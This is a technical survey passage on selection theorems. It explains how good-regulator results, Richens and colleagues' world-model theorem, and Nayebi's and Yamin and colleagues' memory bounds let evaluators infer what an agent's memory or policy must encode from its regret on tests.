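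Calculating the value of an extracted controller proves that its number of memory states is enough to reach that value, whatever the original network stored. Probes and edits cannot prove this. As with RECAP, a failed extraction does not prove that more memory is necessary. Showing that every good agent must keep certain information requires a theorem about all policies that perform well. "Inferring internal structure from good performance" covers such theorems.

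## Inferring internal structure from good performance

Selection theorems let us derive facts about an agent's internal structure from its performance. If a theorem's premises hold for an agent and the tests it takes, an evaluator can infer from the test scores alone what the agent must be keeping track of.

### From regulators to selection theorems

The idea goes back to Conant and Ashby, who claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. More than 1,700 works cite the paper, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still dispute whether Conant and Ashby proved the claim.

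A regulator, in Conant and Ashby's sense, chooses actions to make some outcome as predictable as possible. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) reconstructs their proof, in which the regulator sees the system's state directly. If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce a single outcome in each state and gain nothing by varying their action within a state. The simplest of them chooses its action as a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

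Trivial cases satisfy this definition. A regulator that copies its input counts as a model of that input. A valve that is always shut keeps the level of a sealed tank constant in any weather. Its position is a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. For this reason, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do not accept the theorem as evidence of a model.

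Wentworth fixes this by letting information arrive in two rounds. Suppose a physician reads some test results, keeps a summary of them, and learns only later how costly treatment would be for this patient. If treatment were always best above a 1 percent probability of disease, the summary would need only one bit. But if the later information can put the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, the summary must determine the exact probability. For example, the physician has to distinguish a probability of 0.30 from one of 0.31, because the best decision differs when the threshold is 0.305.

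The general version assumes that any two different beliefs about the system make different actions optimal under some possible later information. The memory of an optimal regulator then determines the belief. If the memory also holds as little information as possible, it holds only the belief. Wentworth later proposed a research program on results of this kind, which he called selection theorems.

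### Why long goals require a world model

Richens and colleagues apply the idea to agents that can pursue many goals. Their main theorem assumes that

- the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent always sees the true state and makes no random choices;
- for every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

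The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.053. Richens and colleagues call such a set of estimates a world model.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3. The agent has to pull it 100 times, and its first action commits it to the gate opening either at most k times or more than k times. An optimal agent commits to "more than k" for every k up to 29, and to "at most k" from 30 onward. An observer who sets this goal for every k sees the agent's choice change at k = 30 and estimates the probability as 30/100, or 0.3.

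An agent does not need a world model if it must reach each of its goals in one step. Suppose one action always leads to room 1, another always leads to room 2, and a third leads to room 1 with probability p and otherwise to room 2. An agent that only has to be in a given room at the next step never needs the third action, so it can behave the same way for every p. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for one-step goals gives no information about any transition probability.

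They also tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which the agent's average regret stayed below 0.04.

The environment's transition probabilities are fixed, so an agent can store them in its parameters. The theorem therefore sets no lower bound on the memory an agent carries from step to step.

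### Opposite bets after the same memory state

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a theorem about memory under partial observation. After some history, the agent receives a test consisting of a sequence of actions and an event, such as a gate opening. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, the actions are carried out, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

If the event's probability is 1/2 + m or 1/2 − m, the better bet succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the worse bet with probability 1/2 − m. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w succeeds with probability 1/2 + m − 2mw. As a fraction of the best success probability, its regret is

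2mw / (1/2 + m) = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If two histories end in the same observation and leave the agent in the same memory state, the agent bets for the event in a given test with the same probability q after both. If that event has probability at least 1/2 + g after the first history and at most 1/2 − g after the second, the agent makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − q after the first and q after the second, which averages to one half for every q. Since 4m/(1 + 2m) grows with m, the average regret on this test is at least half of 4g/(1 + 2g).

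Let F be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories shares a memory state and that a randomly drawn test calls for such opposite bets. Then

average regret ≥ F · ½ · 4g/(1 + 2g).

For g = 0.25, each conflict causes an average regret of at least 1/3, so a measured regret of 0.05 means that F is at most 15 percent.

How informative this is depends on the tests. If 60 percent of the draws require opposite bets with this margin, memory must distinguish the two histories in at least three quarters of those draws. If only 10 percent do, an agent that never distinguishes any pair could still have a regret of 0.05.

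In the corridor, the two signs form such a pair, and the test is whether turning left earns the reward. The margin is one half, so the regret bound is also one half, which is exactly the regret of a memoryless agent. The pair works like a decision witness with two labels, for which Fano's inequality gave a bound of zero.

Nayebi's theorem covers agents that make random choices and requires only low average regret, whereas Richens and colleagues assume good performance on every goal. Nayebi also gives an average-case version of their result for fully observed environments. With an average regret of 0.05, g = 0.25 and 10,000 repetitions per goal, the average error in the transition probabilities is at most about 0.09. More repetitions reduce this bound only to 0.075, because an agent with low average regret can still fail on some goals, however long they are.

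### What fair bets leave out

An agent can choose the better side of every bet without knowing any probabilities. In Nayebi's counterexample, a screen is blank at first and then shows either 0 forever or 1 forever, whatever the agent does. The probability of 0 is r, which is above one half. Whatever the exact value of r, the best policy is to bet for an event about the future screens if it includes the sequence of all 0s, and against it otherwise.

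This policy is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so even an observer who sees the agent's answers to every possible bet cannot tell the two environments apart, although the probabilities of what the screen will show differ between them.

Nayebi fixes this by varying the odds. The agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery that succeeds with a known probability λ. At λ = 0.75, it should take the lottery if r is 0.6 and bet on 0 if r is 0.9. If λ takes K evenly spaced values, the share at which the agent bets on the event estimates the event's probability. For an event with probability 0.73 and ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent bets on the event seven times, so the estimate is 0.7.

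The mean squared error of these estimates is at most 2R + 1/(4K²), where R is the average regret. The table gives its square root for ten lotteries.

| Average regret | Typical error, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |

A regret of 0.05, which gave a useful limit on shared memory states, therefore guarantees little about the exact probabilities.

Varied odds also require more memory. Suppose an early signal tells the agent whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. With fair bets, the agent can forget the signal without increasing its regret. But if it forgets the signal and then faces the lottery at λ = 0.75, its average regret is at least 0.083, the value it gets by always taking the lottery.

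Recovering the rule for updating these probabilities after each action and observation requires further assumptions. Nayebi recovers the rule for environments where it is linear in a fixed list of test probabilities.

### Domains that require different actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for ordinary actions instead of bets. Their agent sees its state but not its domain, which determines how actions work and stays fixed for the episode. Suppose two domains share a bottleneck state where, for the same goal, no action is good in both domains. The bound depends on

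- ρ, the lowest probability with which a near-optimal policy is at the bottleneck at step t;
- Δ, the least value that a bad action there loses;
- ε, the most that the agent loses in either domain, compared with the best policy for that domain.

If the agent takes a bad action with probability w when it is at the bottleneck, it loses at least ργ^tΔw. So w is at most η = ε/(ργ^tΔ). The agent therefore picks one of the first domain's good actions with probability at least 1 − η in that domain, and with probability at most η in the other. The domain can affect this choice only through memory, so the distributions of memory states in the two domains must differ by at least as much:

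distance ≥ 1 − 2η.

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of memory states. If the agent reaches the bottleneck at different times in the two domains, each domain has its own η, and the bound subtracts both from 1.

For ρ = 0.9, γ = 0.99, t = 20, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, η is 0.136 and the distance is at least 0.73. Someone who saw only the agent's memory state could guess which of two equally likely domains it was in with at least 86 percent accuracy. The lower bound on the distance falls to zero if ε is instead 0.2, or if the agent reaches the bottleneck at step 200.

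Choosing the right action can take much less knowledge than predicting what every action does, so Yamin and colleagues need a separate assumption to recover the dynamics. They add probe goals, whose values are averages of some function of the next state, and assume that the value of every action for every probe can be estimated from memory to within some error. If that error is 0.02 and the probes match the functions of interest to within 0.01, a decoder can predict the average of each function to within 2 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.06, for functions that range from −1 to 1. Good performance on the original goals does not imply this assumption. It is also close to assuming the conclusion, because if the values of one-step probes can be estimated from memory, so can the relevant facts about the next state.

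### The ForkWorld experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork with one endpoint above and one below. In one domain, the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent sees its position and the endpoint it should reach.

The table shows averages over eight training runs. The third column shows how accurately a linear probe could read the domain from the agent's internal activity when the agent returned to the fork. The last two columns show the error rates for predicting the next position at the fork, first with a decoder that used this activity and then with a constant guess.

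| Agent | Success | Domain probe, later visits | Decoder error | Error of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Window of three observations | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| Current observation, told the domain | 100% | – | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 78% | – | 0% | 52% |

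On the first visit to the fork, the probe performed at chance for all four agents that were not told the domain, because nothing in the corridor reveals it. The agents with memory could distinguish the domains only after trying an arm.

The theorem does not strictly apply to the later visits to the fork. The best policy for a known domain passes the fork only once, so the theorem's bottleneck has to be the first visit. An agent that hasn't been told the domain cannot know it at that point, so it cannot come close enough to the best value in both domains for the theorem to apply. However, a wrong first move lowers the value by only about 0.04, and an agent that turns back still counts as successful. The results support the general idea that agents store the domain when they need it, but they do not test the bound.

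Success rates also depended on training. The recurrent agent that was told which domain it was in needed no memory, but it still failed in 22 percent of episodes. The memoryless agent did much worse than the 50 percent it could have achieved by always taking the same action at the fork. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals from the two domains.

The 50 percent ceiling that the paper gives for any memoryless agent applies only to deterministic ones. Suppose the goal is the upper endpoint. An agent can tell from its position which arm it is in, so without memory it could choose "up" in the first cell of the lower arm, "down" in the second, and randomly between the two at the fork and in the upper arm. It would always escape from the lower arm in the normal domain, and would succeed in about 60 percent of episodes overall.

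### Two ways to extend the result to partial observation

Richens and colleagues mention full observation as a limitation of their theorem. Cifuentes (2026) removes this assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and also allows random choices, provided δ is below one half. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals with 201 subgoals, the error bound rises from 0.053 to 0.079.

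The theorem holds even if all states look the same, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent's first action commits it to one side of an either-or goal. From then on it can move at random, since it will eventually try the action in question often enough and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Its first choice reveals which side is more likely, so its first choices across many such goals reveal the transition probabilities. Within an episode, however, it only has to remember whether it has made its first choice, so an agent can contain a complete world model in this sense with just one bit of memory.

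Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is somewhat counterintuitive, since the agent can achieve a goal without realizing it. The result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead of states. For example, if all states look the same, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer cannot recover them. A time penalty could also break the proof, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

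In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav aim to recover a model of observations rather than hidden states. They assume episodes can restart, so an evaluator can recreate a history and probe the agent again from the same point. An agent optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. The evaluator can also accept histories that lead to nearly the same belief as the target history, which adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

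| Result | What the agent sees | Performance required | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | True state | Near-optimal for all goals up to a given length | The policy encodes transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | Observations | The same, for goals about true states | The policy encodes transition probabilities |
| Goyal and Yadav | Observations, with restarts | Optimal for a rich class of goals | The agent encodes a model of its observations |
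| Nayebi | Observations | Low average regret on bets | Memory separates most histories that need opposite bets |
| Yamin and colleagues | State but not domain | Near-optimal in every domain | Memory differs between conflicting domains |

### From pairs of histories to bits

If K histories end in the same observation and an agent must distinguish every pair, it needs K memory states, or log₂ K bits. An agent with a small average regret may merge some pairs, so the number of states it needs is harder to determine.

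Suppose an agent sees a string of ten random bits and is then tested on a random set of positions in the string. A light comes on with probability 0.75 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and with probability 0.25 otherwise. The agent bets on whether the light will come on. For any two of the 1,024 possible strings, the best bets are opposite on exactly half of the tests, with a margin of 0.25. An agent with no regret therefore needs 1,024 memory states, or ten bits.

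If the agent's regret is 0.05, Nayebi's theorem limits conflicts within a memory state to 15 percent of draws. Each pair conflicts on half of the tests, so up to 30 percent of randomly drawn pairs may share a state. Four memory states are enough to stay within this limit, so the theorem proves only that the agent needs at least two bits of memory.

Counting strings instead of pairs gives a much better bound, because two randomly drawn strings rarely share a state, even if every string shares one with some other string. Two strings that share a state conflict on half of the tests, with an average regret of at least 1/3 per conflict, so their average regret is at least 1/6. The same bound holds for larger groups. A regret of 0.05 then allows at most 30 percent of the strings to share a state with another string. The remaining strings, at least 717 of them, each need their own state, which takes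 ten bits.

The distance between two memory distributions also gives a lower bound on how much information memory holds. In the numerical case above, where the two domains are equally likely, a distance of 0.73 means that memory holds at least 0.43 bits about the domain. With more domains, the distances between pairs do not determine the number of memory states. For example, two memory states are enough to keep three domains at least 1/2 apart if the first state has probability 1 in one domain, 1/2 in another and 0 in the third. Different pairs may also conflict at different bottlenecks, and the agent might learn what it needs just before each one.

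### Checking the premises

An agent's high score shows that its memory holds a certain fact only if the tests depend on that fact. In the corridor with a colored sign, an agent that only has to turn the correct way can forget the color, however well it performs. Nayebi likewise notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

The agent must also form its memory before it learns which test it will face. If it knew in advance which of n bits it would be asked about, it could store only that bit. In Nayebi's theorem, the memory state is a function of the history and cannot depend on the test.

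Good average performance doesn't show that an agent remembers something if few of the tests depend on it. If 2 percent of the tests require the color of the sign, an agent that has forgotten it but answers everything else perfectly has an average regret of about 0.02.

Calculating regret also requires knowing the best possible success rate. A success rate of 71 percent means a regret of about 0.05 if the best possible rate is 75 percent, but 0.29 if it is 100 percent. Sampling error can weaken the conclusion further. If the best rate is 75 percent and the evaluator measures a regret of 0.05 over 1,000 independent bets, the true regret could easily be 0.09. The limit on F would then be about 27 percent instead of 15 percent.

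Finally, both memory theorems assume that the agent's choice depends on the history only through its memory state. If the evaluator counts only the agent's hidden state as memory, an agent that relies on notes in a file or any other artifact violates this assumption.

Even if all these premises hold, they imply only that the agent's memory distinguishes certain histories. An agent that stores its whole history distinguishes all of them, so it satisfies every theorem of this kind without compressing anything. A transformer with its full context available is one example. It might compute an event's probability only after receiving the test, so its low regret does not show that it formed a belief while reading.

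We need another assumption to conclude that an agent compresses its history. Wentworth assumes that memory holds as little information as possible. Nayebi considers agents that merge all histories that require the same confident bets. Two such agents must divide the tested histories into the same classes if their regret vanishes and the tests cover every relevant distinction. Their memories then differ only in their labels for these classes. Trained agents may not satisfy such an assumption, since the game-playing agents that Wang and colleagues studied retained a lot of information they did not need.

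### Distinctions, world models and beliefs

A theorem that requires memory to distinguish two histories does not determine how memory represents the difference. An agent could store a string of ten bits as ten separate values or as a single number from 1 to 1,024. Nayebi shows that if tests come in separate blocks, low regret limits how much memory can merge histories within each block, and calls this informational modularity. But the memory itself need not have separate parts. A robot tested on the grasp side in one block and on the slot in another could store both answers as a single number from 1 to 4.

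Another of Nayebi's corollaries concerns hidden regimes that reverse which bet is best. Memory must distinguish these regimes when the difference matters. Nayebi compares the variables that track them to emotions, which also influence behavior across many tasks, but describes this as a claim about functional organization that does not depend on any theory of emotion or experience. But the corollary requires less than the comparison suggests, because one bit that affects only one kind of bet can satisfy it.

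Whether an agent has a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities. Nayebi includes any internal mechanism that is enough to determine or approximate the probabilities of the tested events. For fair bets, an agent needs only what Nayebi calls a minimal, decision-relevant version, and knowing which events are more likely than not is enough.

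Richens and colleagues state that their result proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. An outside observer reconstructs the model's probabilities from the agent's responses to many goals.

Yamin and colleagues argue that their theorem differs from the classical result that a belief is sufficient for optimal control, because it shows what any near-optimal agent's memory must contain, whether or not the agent follows Bayes' rule. But since the theorem covers every kind of memory, it cannot show that an agent represents a belief. In ForkWorld, an agent could remember which action last moved it up, without representing the probability of either domain.

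Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat beliefs as something an observer attributes to an agent. They consider deterministic systems in which some joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a nonempty set of good joint states that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief about which environment states are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new input.

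This theorem needs hardly any assumptions, but the beliefs it guarantees can be trivial. For example, the valve that always stays shut has only one state, which an observer can interpret as the belief that any weather is possible. Observers who choose different sets of good joint states can also attribute different beliefs to the same agent. Virgo and colleagues accept this but argue that the attribution is not arbitrary, because the patterns of behavior that make it possible are real properties of the system.
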